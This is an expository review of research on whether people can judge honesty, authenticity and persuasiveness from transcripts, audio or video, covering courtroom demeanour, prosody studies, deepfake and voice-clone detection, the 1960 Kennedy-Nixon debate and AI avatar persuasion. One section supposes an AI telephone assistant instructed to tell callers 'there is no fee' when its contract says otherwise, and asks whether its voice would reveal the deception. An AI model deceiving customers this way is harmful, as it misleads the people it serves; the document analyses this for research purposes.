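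Differences between the judges in that study explained 46% of the variation in confidence but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. So a reviewer who feels sure after watching a speaker is probably no more reliable than one who feels unsure.

Levine advises interviewers to ignore cues and demeanour, learn about the case beforehand, and check what people say against other evidence. An honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. Levine has no visual memory and could not honestly describe an event in visual detail. An interviewer who expects such detail from truthful people might wrongly conclude that Levine was lying.

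### Demeanour in court

Courts have relied on demeanour for much longer than psychologists have studied it. An appeal court usually works from a transcript and is reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court reasoned that only the trial judge can notice the variations in demeanour and tone of voice that affect whether a listener believes a witness.

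The Court also reasoned that trial judges are experienced at finding facts, and that repeating their work on appeal would use a lot of court resources and probably add little accuracy. But it allowed appeal courts to reject testimony that documents contradict or that is implausible in itself, even if the trial judge found the witness credible.

Some judges have long doubted the value of demeanour. In the *Palitana*, an English marine insurance case of 1924, Lord Justice Atkin wrote that comparing evidence with known facts was worth far more than demeanour. In *SS (Sri Lanka)*, an immigration case of 2018, Lord Justice Leggatt wrote that inferring truthfulness from demeanour is usually unreliable and often dangerous. He warned that such impressions may reflect a judge's prejudices, and recommended checking whether a witness's account is consistent with itself and with the other evidence.

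The law professor Olin Guy Wellborn reached a similar conclusion in *Demeanor* (1991), a review of the psychological experiments. He found that ordinary people could not use demeanour effectively to decide whether to believe a witness, and saw some evidence that seeing it made them less accurate. If he is right, an appeal judge with a transcript loses little by not having seen the witness. The trial judge's experience and the cost of a second hearing would still be reasons to defer to the trial judge.

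In Anthony Navarro's murder appeal, his lawyer, Targow, cited truth-default theory to argue that the trial court should have let the defence make its opening statement before the prosecution's witnesses testified. He argued that jurors cannot reliably spot a lying witness by watching, so they needed to know the defence's version of events while they listened to the cross-examination. This is one side's argument, and the theory does not show that the timing of the opening statement changed the verdict. But the argument does follow Levine's advice to judge content in context.

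The dispute over demeanour is sharpest when a witness wears a *niqab*, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes. In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), a Muslim woman who said that two relatives had sexually assaulted her wanted to wear one while testifying. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada declined to set a fixed rule and told judges to weigh religious freedom against trial fairness in each case. It accepted that seeing a witness's face is strongly connected to a fair trial, because facial expressions help the court assess credibility and help the cross-examiner decide what to ask next. Justice Abella dissented, pointing out that courts already hear witnesses whose demeanour is partly hidden, such as those who testify through an interpreter.

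Leach and colleagues (2016), in *Less Is More?*, tested whether a veil makes lies harder to detect. They randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth as witnesses while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which leaves the face visible) or no veil. In the first experiment, 232 Canadians judged women in either kind of veil more accurately than women without one, and showed no sign of a negative bias against veiled women. A second experiment, with 291 people in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, partly replicated the accuracy result.

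These results are strong evidence against the belief that people need to see a face to detect a lie. They are weaker evidence that covering the face helps, since the hijab also improved accuracy and does not hide the face. The experiments assigned veils at random, so the women wearing them may have behaved differently from women who wear one every day. The judges also only watched, so the experiments do not test the Canadian majority's other argument, that a lawyer uses a witness's expression to choose the next question.

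### What makes a voice sound honest

Very small changes in *prosody*, the pitch, pace and loudness of speech, can affect how honest a speaker sounds. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used software to vary these at random in recordings of invented words. Twenty native French speakers each heard 880 pairs of recordings, each pair using the same voice and word. In one session they chose the recording in each pair that sounded more certain, and in another, a week earlier or later, the one that sounded more dishonest. Because they had to choose one recording from each pair, truth bias did not affect the results.

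The researchers then compared the average sound of the chosen and rejected versions at successive points in the word. This revealed the pattern that listeners were implicitly looking for. The patterns for certainty and honesty were very similar. Words sounded more certain and more honest when their pitch fell towards the end, while average pitch predicted neither judgment well. The French research organisation CNRS adds that the reliable-sounding version was spoken quickly and was loudest in the middle of the word.

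Goupil and colleagues tested the pattern in further experiments by imposing it on new recordings. It affected judgments of both certainty and honesty, listeners perceived it across languages, and it changed how well they remembered the words. The researchers also told some listeners that a speaker might be trying to deceive them. This warning did not change how they judged certainty, but it made them disagree more about honesty. A confident tone can mean that a speaker knows the answer or is putting on an act, and listeners can't tell which from the sound alone.

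The recordings were of invented words, which cannot be true or false, so nobody in them was lying. Software made some versions seem honest and others dishonest by changing only the sound. The same method could make a telephone assistant seem more honest when it says "there is no fee", whether or not the contract includes one.

However, human prosody does carry some information. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, showed 40 people an invented word for 16 milliseconds and asked them to say aloud which of two words it was. The participants were alone, so they had no listener to impress. Across 9,033 spoken answers, pitch, loudness and duration reflected both how confident people felt and whether they were right, including information about accuracy that the speakers were not aware of. A computer could distinguish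 correct from incorrect answers by their sound with up to 60% accuracy.

This shows that a human voice can reveal a state of mind the speaker has not put into words, but the participants were all trying to answer correctly, so it is not evidence that lies sound different.

### Could an AI give itself away?

Judging someone's honesty from their demeanour depends on what might be called the leakage assumption, which Levine breaks into three steps: lying involves a different psychological state from telling the truth, that state changes behaviour, and observers can therefore detect the lie from the behaviour. *Nonverbal cues to deception* lists states that researchers have proposed, including fear, delight at fooling somebody, the mental effort of lying and the effort to appear honest.

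The assumption is already doubtful when applied to people. Levine criticises its defenders for explaining away failures. For example, if liars in an experiment show no signs of fear, a researcher can say that the stakes were too low and cite the missing signs as evidence.

All the experiments described above used human speakers, so we can only infer how the assumption applies to AI. An AI might well meet the first condition in some form, because a language model's internal activity could differ between an answer that matches its information and one that contradicts it. Whether anyone could hear or see that difference depends on how the system produces its voice and face.

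In a cascaded voice system whose synthesiser receives only text from the language model,

P(sound | text, state) = P(sound | text)

where "state" is whatever was going on inside the language model. In words, once the text is fixed, the model's state makes no difference to the sound. Suppose the model writes "There is no fee" to one customer because the contract says so, and to another because someone has instructed it to mislead callers. The synthesiser gets the same four words both times. It may say them slightly differently, but the difference cannot tell a listener which customer the model deceived.

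Real systems may not be so strict. The language model might send instructions about tone along with the words, and those instructions could differ between a lie and a truth. The time it takes to reply could also hint at a lie, if composing a false answer requires more computation. But a slow network or a search of the company's records would cause the same delay. And a synthesiser that stumbles over an unusual surname may sound unsure even when the answer is true.

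When software computes an avatar's face from the audio, as in Kravtsov and colleagues' system, the face is one step further than the audio from the language model's reasons for its answer.

The case against leakage is weaker for a speech-to-speech model. One model produces both words and tone, so its internal state could in principle affect the tone separately from the words. Some causes of leakage that researchers propose in people don't apply, because the model has no vocal folds to tense and probably no fear of being caught. But it has learned from recordings of human speech, in which confidence and doubt affect the voice, so it may have learned to sound hesitant when its information is poor.

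The speech model may equally have learned only which tone usually goes with which words. It would then say "I think there may be a fee" hesitantly and "there is no fee" confidently, regardless of what it had read in the contract. Developers can also train a voice to sound warm and assured all the time, which would hide any connection between its tone and the basis for its answer. And if another model supplies the answer, the speech model may have no more information about where it came from than a synthesiser does.

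Researchers could test this by having a speech-to-speech model say "there is no fee" many times. Half the time, its documents would confirm the statement. The other half, its documents would contradict the statement and its instructions would tell it to mislead. Because the words would be identical, they could not give listeners any clue. If listeners or a computer could tell the two sets apart with a d′ reliably above zero, the tone would carry information that the words lack. Listeners might still fail where a computer succeeded, because the model's signs of deception need not resemble the human ones they are used to. Those signs could also change whenever the developer retrained the voice.

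## Is the recording real? A question on which transcripts do worst

Sound and picture add little when people judge whether somebody is lying, but they have helped a great deal when people judge whether a recording is genuine. The two questions can have opposite answers. If a camera films a minister telling parliament that she never met a certain lobbyist, although she had dinner with him the week before, the recording is genuine but the statement is a lie. Now suppose a prankster uses software to make a video in which the same minister admits that her department overspent by £2 million last year, which it did. The statement is true although the video is fake, and the question of whether the minister was lying doesn't arise, because she never said anything.

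Evidence that settles whether a recording is real may be useless for deciding whether the speaker's statements are true, and vice versa. An expert in video forensics could tell which recording is fake without knowing anything about the dinner or the accounts. A journalist could check both statements against the minister's diary and the department's accounts without seeing either video.

### Real and fabricated speeches by two presidents

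*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants. In the first, 501 people answered questions such as "Did Joseph Biden say that?" about short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Someone who thought Biden was lying should still have answered yes if the speech was real.

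Half of the 32 speeches, which averaged 21 seconds, were genuine. For the rest, the researchers wrote a script, had a voice actor read it, and used software to fit the lips in real footage to the new words. Some speeches matched the politician's known views and others contradicted them, so that plausibility would be a poor guide. Each speech appeared in a randomly chosen format. Participants correctly judged whether speeches were real 57% of the time with transcripts, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound.

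Another 41,313 people found the test online on their own. Their scores followed the same order, from 43% with transcripts to 83% with video and sound. Transcript readers did worse than chance, presumably because they had mistaken ideas about what each man would say.

In this experiment, sound and picture helped people recognise genuine speeches, and helped them even more with fakes. One might have expected a fabricated video to fool more people than a fabricated quotation, because video tends to make events more believable.

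The advantage shrank when the fakes improved. In the second experiment, 302 people watched videos with better lip movements. They spotted 83% of the fakes that used an actor's voice, but only 72% of those that used a synthetic voice trained on the president's own. In the third experiment, which used only the synthetic voices, 1,006 participants scored 58% with transcripts, 65% with audio and 74% with video and sound. Audio's lead over transcripts fell from 24 percentage points to 7. The synthetic voices may not explain the whole drop, because participants in the third experiment also no longer learned after each answer whether they had been right.

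The fourth experiment tested the effect of a perfectly realistic picture. The researchers took genuine footage and either kept the president's voice or replaced it with an actor reading the same words. The 206 participants had to say whose voice it was, and they were right about 80% of the time with or without the picture. But they answered "actor" 55% of the time when they only listened and 45% when they also watched. The picture made them more likely to accept either voice as the president's, but no better or worse at telling the two apart. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 in both conditions, while response bias (c) moved from roughly −0.17 without the picture to +0.17 with it.

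In the last experiment, the researchers asked 200 people what came to mind, without mentioning fabrication. Participants expressed suspicion about 32% of the fabricated videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones. For audio the figures were 13% and 9%, and for transcripts 7% and 5%. Video was again the best medium for noticing a fake, though about two-thirds of the responses to fabricated videos raised no doubt.

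### Why the order differs from lie detection

Speakers give few reliable clues that they are lying, but a fabricated recording offers clues left by the process that made it. The lips may be slightly out of sync with the words, the intonation may be flat, or the echo may change mid-sentence. A transcript removes all of these clues, so readers can only judge whether the words sound like something the person would say. If a forger makes a cloned voice repeat what the real person once said, the two transcripts are identical and readers have to guess.

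An experiment with deaf and hearing people shows how much spotting a fake depends on access to the altered part of the recording. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people genuine video clips and clips with a fake voice, a fake face or both. When only the voice was fake, hearing participants spotted 90.3% of the fakes. Deaf participants without cochlear implants spotted 41.2%, and they called genuine clips fake about as often. When both voice and face were fake, accuracy was between 84% and 87% in every group.

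Flaws of this kind are also temporary, because companies that sell synthetic voices and video keep working to remove them, whereas human liars are probably about as hard to catch today as they were in 1941. Groh and colleagues made their best fakes with 2023 technology, so their percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in a clone of Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs software, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 ordinary Americans. Listeners who heard a voice and its clone in succession thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group of 300 heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They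 correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips, and most clips lasted only a few seconds.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners were even worse at detecting clones. The 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, giving an average d′ of 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. Another 50 listeners could usually tell real voices from AI voices that did not imitate a particular person (d′ = 1.30).

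Both groups heard the same 40 recordings of real people. The group that heard them among the easily recognised AI voices accepted 81% of the real recordings as human, compared with 62% for the group that heard them among clones. Convincing fakes can therefore make people doubt genuine recordings.

Something similar may be happening outside the laboratory. Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game, this time with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, rather than worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

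Their figures support this only in part. Players who call more genuine clips fake without catching more fakes have also become worse at telling the two apart. The percentages imply that discrimination (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, while bias (c) moved only from 0 to −0.1, a slight leaning towards "fake". The new game also drew partly on newer collections of genuine speech, which may have been harder to recognise as genuine. Among the fakes, players had the most trouble with voices from commercial services, catching 61.3% of them.

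Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos from an older collection of deepfakes, learned which were fake, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

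### Generated video

The deepfakes in Groh and colleagues' experiments altered existing footage, but newer systems can generate an entire scene from a written description. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people silent clips of historical scenes, film scenes and landscapes. Viewers spotted 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text and 79% of those that another system had made by animating a still image. They recognised 64% of the real footage as real.

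*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for judging speakers. It used muted five-second clips of one person talking. An estimated 118 students spotted 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent generators. In the same sessions, they spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two collections that used mostly older techniques, such as face swapping. They recognised about three-quarters of the real clips in each collection.

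Detection rates varied widely between generators. Students identified as fake 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that one version of LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so on average they could not tell this LTX version's videos from real ones.

The subject of a video also affects how well people can tell whether it is real. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), people correctly judged 81% of ASMR clips from a version of Veo 3.1 and 91% from OpenAI's Sora 2. ASMR videos are built around quiet sounds such as tapping and whispering, and may expose flaws that a clip of somebody talking does not.

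The main results are below. Except for Lavan and colleagues' figure, the d′ values are rough calculations from the overall percentages.

| | Material | Fakes spotted | Real clips recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, first experiment | Video with an actor's voice | 87% | 85% | 2.2 |
| Groh and colleagues, second experiment | Video with a synthetic voice | 72% | 86% | 1.7 |
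| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial voices | 61% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video from Veo 3 | 43% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video of speakers | 53% | 76% | 0.8 |

No published experiment seems to have used current generators to repeat Groh and colleagues' comparison of transcripts, audio and video, so any estimate of the remaining advantage over transcripts has to combine separate tests. Audio has probably lost most of its advantage. In the two experiments on cloned voices, listeners' accuracy averaged 64% and 52% across real and fake clips. People reading transcripts of those clips would have scored about 50%, because the clones read the same kinds of sentences as the real speakers. Audio's lead would therefore be between 2 and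 14 points, compared with 24 in Groh and colleagues' first experiment.

Viewers have done better on average with silent video of people talking. The students in the DF26 test averaged 64%, the same as Groh and colleagues' viewers, but they had no advantage left on videos from the best generator.

The figure for video with sound is the least certain. In Pasternak and colleagues' study, hearing participants were right 88% of the time, so people can still catch many fakes that alter a real recording. But Sarfraz and colleagues and Shykula and colleagues removed the sound from their generated videos, and systems such as Veo 3 can now produce matching speech. That speech might contain flaws that the picture lacks, or it might make the scene more convincing.

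*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) shows why results from video should be interpreted carefully. In this small experiment, 30 people judged cloned voices of newsreaders. They were right 68% of the time when they only listened and 75% when they also saw news footage. The footage never showed the newsreader, so it contained no evidence about the voice. Everyone did the video task last, so practice may explain at least some of the improvement.

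### When the listener already knows it is an AI

The telephone company's reviewers already know that their assistant's voice is synthetic and that the recording comes from the company's own system. They need to find out whether the assistant was honest about the cancellation fee. Being able to detect synthetic speech will not help them with that, because the assistant gives true and false answers in the same synthetic voice. The poor results for transcripts in these experiments are therefore not a reason for the reviewers to listen or watch.

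Hearing the audio would matter if reviewers had to establish whether somebody had altered a recording. Suppose a customer sends in an audio file in which a company's AI assistant says "there is no fee", while the company's records have it saying "there is no fee after the first year". Somebody may have cut the end of the sentence. A transcript of the customer's file would repeat the cut, so a reviewer would have to examine the audio itself.

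Listening may not be enough either. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could label a clip as real, fake or partly fake. They correctly identified only 16% of the partly fake clips, about half the rate expected from random guessing. An altered recording of an AI could be even harder to detect. Synthetic words inserted into a human recording may not quite match the surrounding speech, but a forger with access to the assistant's own synthesiser can add words in the same voice as the rest. Software that detects synthetic speech wouldn't help, because it should flag the unaltered recording too.

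The reviewer would do better to compare the customer's file with the company's stored copy. The company could also sign each recording as it is made, using a standard such as C2PA, which cryptographically attaches information about a file's origin. Anyone could then check whether the file had been changed. Pasternak and colleagues point out that such standards need widespread adoption, but this is less of a problem for a company that makes and keeps its own recordings. If the signed copy also ends at "there is no fee", the customer's file is genuine, but the reviewer still has to look up the contract.

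## Does seeing or hearing a person make an argument more persuasive?

A viewer may be certain that a recording is genuine and still disagree with it, so whether sound and picture make people more likely to agree is a separate question. The most famous answer comes from the first televised debate between US presidential candidates, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, on 26 September 1960. According to a story that journalists still repeat, radio listeners thought Nixon had won, while television viewers, who could see him sweating, preferred Kennedy.

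### The debate of 1960

Only one polling firm, Sindlinger, identified radio listeners as a separate group, according to Media Myth Alert, a blog about errors that journalists pass on. Professor Buzzkill's *Kennedy-Nixon Debates in the Election of 1960* (2016) gives the firm's figures. Among radio listeners, 49% named Nixon as the winner and 21% named Kennedy. Television viewers were almost evenly split even in this survey, the source of the story, with 30% naming Kennedy and 29% naming Nixon.

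Sindlinger seems to have questioned only 282 radio listeners, as Oxford University Press notes on its blog. In a random sample of that size, Nixon's 28-point lead would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone would not explain it. The bigger problem is that people who relied on the radio were unusual, because most American homes had a television by 1960. The political scientist James Druckman has pointed out that they may have favoured Nixon from the start.

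The communication scholars David Vancil and Sue Pendell criticized the evidence in a 1987 article. They added that even if viewers disliked Nixon's appearance, that does not prove it cost him the debate. The Hill quotes them as calling that inference a "classic post hoc fallacy".

Nixon's words may have hurt him too. He told the audience that he and Kennedy agreed on the country's goals and disagreed only about means, and the columnist Joseph Alsop joked that he seemed about to endorse the Democratic platform. The Conversation's *What people say today about the first televised presidential debate* reports that people at first considered the debate roughly a draw. The idea that it had ruined Nixon took hold later, probably because people wanted an explanation for Kennedy's victory. W. Joseph Campbell, who has traced the story's history, considers the data on radio listeners too sparse and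 imprecise to support any broad conclusion.

In an experiment published in 2003, Druckman randomly assigned people to watch the first Kennedy-Nixon debate or only listen to it. Viewers were more likely than listeners to think that Kennedy had won, and they relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities. Because people were assigned at random, their earlier political leanings are unlikely to explain these differences.

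The evidence supports one part of the story, that seeing Kennedy and Nixon can change who people think won. Nobody knows whether it did so in 1960, because Druckman's participants were judging historical figures, not candidates they might vote for. Naming a winner is also different from changing one's mind, since a Nixon supporter could concede that Kennedy had done better and still vote for Nixon.

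### Difficult arguments

The psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly tested when one medium persuades better than another. Most earlier reviewers had agreed that speech persuades more than print. Chaiken's master's thesis, which Eagly supervised, found the evidence weaker than those reviews implied (*An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, 1975). In a 1934 study, for instance, students' opinions shifted most after a live speech, less after a speech over a loudspeaker and least after a printed one, but none of the average changes was statistically reliable.

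For the thesis, Chaiken told 252 students that they were helping to evaluate a law school's training programme. They learned about a company that had not paid its unionised workers a Christmas bonus. Then they read, heard or watched an argument of about 955 words that the company owed the workers nothing, presented by a law student played by an amateur actor. The argument had two versions that made the same points, one in fairly short sentences and plain words, and the other in longer sentences and rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Afterwards, the students marked their opinion on a 15-point scale. A control group of 47 gave their opinions after reading only the background facts.

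The table shows how many points closer to the company's position each group was than the control group:

| | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult version | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The easy version was most persuasive on video and the difficult one in writing, a result that Chaiken and Eagly also published in 1976. The overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 7.89, p < 0.001), but the evidence is stronger for the difficult version. When Chaiken compared the groups in pairs, using a strict threshold, the difficult version was significantly more persuasive in writing than on audio, but the easy version's advantage on video over writing was not significant.

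The most likely reason writing had an advantage is that readers can set their own pace. The recordings lasted about seven minutes, and listeners and viewers could not go back. Readers also had seven minutes, which is enough to read 955 words at an ordinary speed and return to the hard parts. On average, readers recalled 2.37 of the three arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. The medium made little difference to how well people understood the easy version.

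Difficulty also made listening and watching less pleasant. Students' ratings of how pleasant the experience was predicted their change of opinion about as well as their memory of the content did. Some may have resisted the difficult speech because it irritated them.

Chaiken explained the results with a theory by the psychologist William McGuire, which divides persuasion into reception (taking in an argument) and yielding (accepting it). In its simplest form:

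chance of persuasion = chance of reception × chance of yielding

Suppose 50% of people who understand an argument on video accept it, compared with 40% of those who understand it in writing. If 90% of people understand an easy argument in either medium, video persuades 45% of people and writing persuades 36%. If 90% of readers but only 50% of viewers understand a difficult argument, video persuades 25% and writing still persuades 36%. These invented numbers reproduce the reversal in the table. However, the experiment provided little direct evidence about yielding. For example, students did not list significantly more counterarguments in one medium than in another.

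How much people remember from each medium can depend on their education. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, describe a 2009 study in which people with no more than a high school education remembered more news from television than from newspapers or the internet, while people with advanced degrees remembered more from the written versions.

### Likeable speakers

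The medium can also change how much people think about the speaker. In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly gave students a written interview that made a speaker seem likeable or unlikeable, and then presented his argument in print, on audio or on video. The likeable speaker was more persuasive on audio and video than in print, while the unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. All the students had read about the speaker beforehand, so the recordings probably made them think about him more while they considered his argument. But Skalski and Tamborini point out in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (2005) that Chaiken and Eagly did not measure this directly.

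*Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, a later experiment with a mobile phone advertisement, partly supports this account. The speaker's likeability mattered more in audio than in writing, but expertise mattered more in writing. Stiff and Mongeau conclude from the wider literature that no medium is more persuasive overall. In their view, video helps speakers the audience likes or trusts and can harm other speakers.

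Delivery can make a speaker more credible without making the argument much more persuasive. Chaiken's actor recorded each version twice, once with a confident voice and posture and once without. Students who heard or saw the confident recordings rated him as more expert, but their opinions moved only slightly further (about 3.8 points, against 3.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers rated him as more expert than listeners or viewers did. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* found that the medium changed how much a powerful or powerless way of speaking affected people's agreement with a recommendation, but not how much it affected their opinion of the speaker.

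In four experiments, however, Van Zant and Berger (2019) found that people who deliberately changed how they spoke to persuade others did influence them. These speakers sounded more confident, and listeners did not consider them less sincere. The results may differ from Chaiken's because Van Zant and Berger let people use their voices naturally, whereas Chaiken coached one actor.

### Believing that it happened and agreeing with it

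Chaiken used only one actor and one labour dispute, so could not tell how far the results would apply to other messages. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 messages on 7,609 Americans. Their first experiment used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of several messages, each participant was randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visual details, or receive nothing.

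People who had watched or read a message then said whether they believed the event had happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had really said that public college should be free. Everyone, including those who had received nothing, said whether they agreed with the message's main claim, in this case that public college should be free. The results are in standard deviations:

| | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
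|---|---|---|
| Belief that it happened, video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement, transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A shift of 0.08 standard deviations would move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, and a shift of 0.26 to about the 60th. Video therefore increased belief much more than agreement. The largest estimated effect on agreement for any message was smaller than the smallest effect on belief. The results varied little with people's age, party or political knowledge.

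To measure belief, the researchers asked people to judge authenticity. All the clips were genuine as far as the researchers knew, so viewers were right to be more confident. This fits Groh and colleagues' finding that people recognise real speeches better on video.

The word "minimal" in the title is fair for individual viewers, since hardly any of them would notice the difference between video and text. But video's total effect was roughly twice that of text. A transcript of a political advertisement moved opinions by 0.07 standard deviations, and adding video's advantage of 0.08 gives about 0.15. A campaign that reached millions of people might well care about that difference.

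Chaiken's effects were much larger. The thesis does not express them in standard deviations, but its F value implies that opinions within a group varied by about 3.2 points, which makes video's advantage for the easy version about 0.6 standard deviations. With 42 students in each group, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.15 to 1.0, so the true advantage may have been far smaller. The students also had no earlier opinion about the Victoria Company's Christmas bonus, while most Americans have probably heard plenty about the minimum wage. Wittenberg and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to ordinary political messages, but they did not vary the messages' difficulty, so their results do not show whether complicated arguments still persuade better in writing.

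Their estimate may be too high because a word-for-word transcript with descriptions of the picture is clumsy to read, and a well-written article might have closed the gap. It may also be too low because participants had to pay attention to whatever they received. In the first experiment, only 4,629 of the 7,982 people who agreed to take part passed a check that they could watch and listen to a clip. On social media, a video might persuade more people because more of them stop to look at it.

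Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, followed up some of these doubts. It draws on eight experiments, including the two described above, with more than 20,000 American adults and over 150 messages. Political videos on Facebook tended to attract more interest than text-based news articles, but people in a controlled experiment did not consistently prefer video when choosing what to view or share. The greater interest on Facebook might therefore come from the videos' subjects or from how the platform promotes them.

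In another of the experiments, more than 2,000 people gave their opinions immediately after a message and again several days later. MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* reports that the effects of video and text both faded slightly, with almost no difference between them at either time. This is the best recent evidence that video has no delayed advantage, although a gap as small as 0.08 standard deviations could go undetected in a sample of that size.

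Other recent work on video is harder to use because much of it doesn't compare video with text. *More than scientists*, a 2025 study of climate videos, found that characteristics of the speaker accounted for over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt from one video to the next. A set of wording features, such as length and a focus on the future, accounted for 3%. This fits the idea that viewers pay a lot of attention to the speaker, but readers might have reacted similarly to a description of the same person. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a 2023 review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. It suggests that readers have to imagine events, while watching takes little mental effort.

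### Hearing an opponent

Hearing an opponent's voice may do more to improve people's view of the opponent than to make them agree. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people explaining strong opinions about abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Then 297 others each watched, heard or read one of the explanations and rated the speaker on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant an average person. Some questions were about thinking, such as whether the speaker was rational and refined, and others were about feeling, such as whether the speaker was warm.

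Among people who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, the average rating for thinking was 0.06 when they read the transcript, 0.63 when they listened and 0.82 when they watched. The difference between listening and reading was 0.55 standard deviations for thinking and 0.40 for feeling. Most of the improvement came with the voice, and the picture added little. People who already agreed with the speaker gave similar ratings for thinking whether they read (0.73) or watched (0.76), and somewhat higher ratings when they only listened (1.01).

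The experiment had only six speakers, one on each side of each issue. Schroeder and colleagues removed most filler words, such as "um", from the transcripts, which should have made the speakers look better on paper. They ran another experiment on the weekend before the 2016 US presidential election, with ten supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and more than 850 judges. The researchers explain in Quartz's *People are going to disagree with you. That doesn't make them stupid* that the supporters also typed out their reasons, in case transcribed speech simply reads badly. Opponents again seemed more thoughtful when people could hear them.

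A fourth experiment examined which features of speech cause the effect. Pauses and changes in intonation may help explain it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*. A pause can suggest that the speaker is thinking, regardless of what they say next.

None of this shows that hearing opponents makes people agree with them. The first experiment did not measure persuasion, because participants gave their opinions on abortion, the war and music before they received the explanation, and the researchers used the answers only to sort them into those who agreed and those who disagreed. Somebody who opposed abortion could have come away thinking that a supporter was rational and warm, and still been just as opposed as before. Wittenberg and colleagues did measure persuasion. The increase they found from sound and picture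 together was only about a fifth as large as the improvement in how thoughtful an opponent seemed when heard.

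## Do voice and avatar systems persuade more than text chatbots?

Wittenberg and colleagues found a small persuasive advantage for video, but they tested recordings of people, and every viewer of a clip saw the same thing. An AI system can answer questions and change its argument during a conversation, and its developer can give it text, a voice or a face. Text chatbots already change many people's opinions, so the question here is how much a voice or a face adds. Two recent experiments randomly assigned people to typed or spoken conversations with an AI, and their results at first appear to disagree.

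### Four avatars and a chatbot

The larger experiment, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested whether an AI could get people to choose products with less packaging. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, an imitation of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes.

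Everyone did a mock shopping task before and after. They picked one product from each of four pairs (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap). The two products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score was the number of low-packaging products they picked, from 0 to 4.

People who had talked with an avatar chose 0.40 to 0.60 more of these products than people who had used the chatbot, after adjustment for their starting scores and personal characteristics. The chatbot did no better than having no conversation at all. (Even the group without a conversation improved by 0.57 products, perhaps because doing the task twice made its purpose fairly obvious.)

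| | Products chosen, compared with the chatbot | Environmental attitudes (1–7), compared with the chatbot | Products chosen two months later, compared with no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.51* | 0.41* | 0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60* | 0.27* | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.50* | 0.20* | 0.29 |
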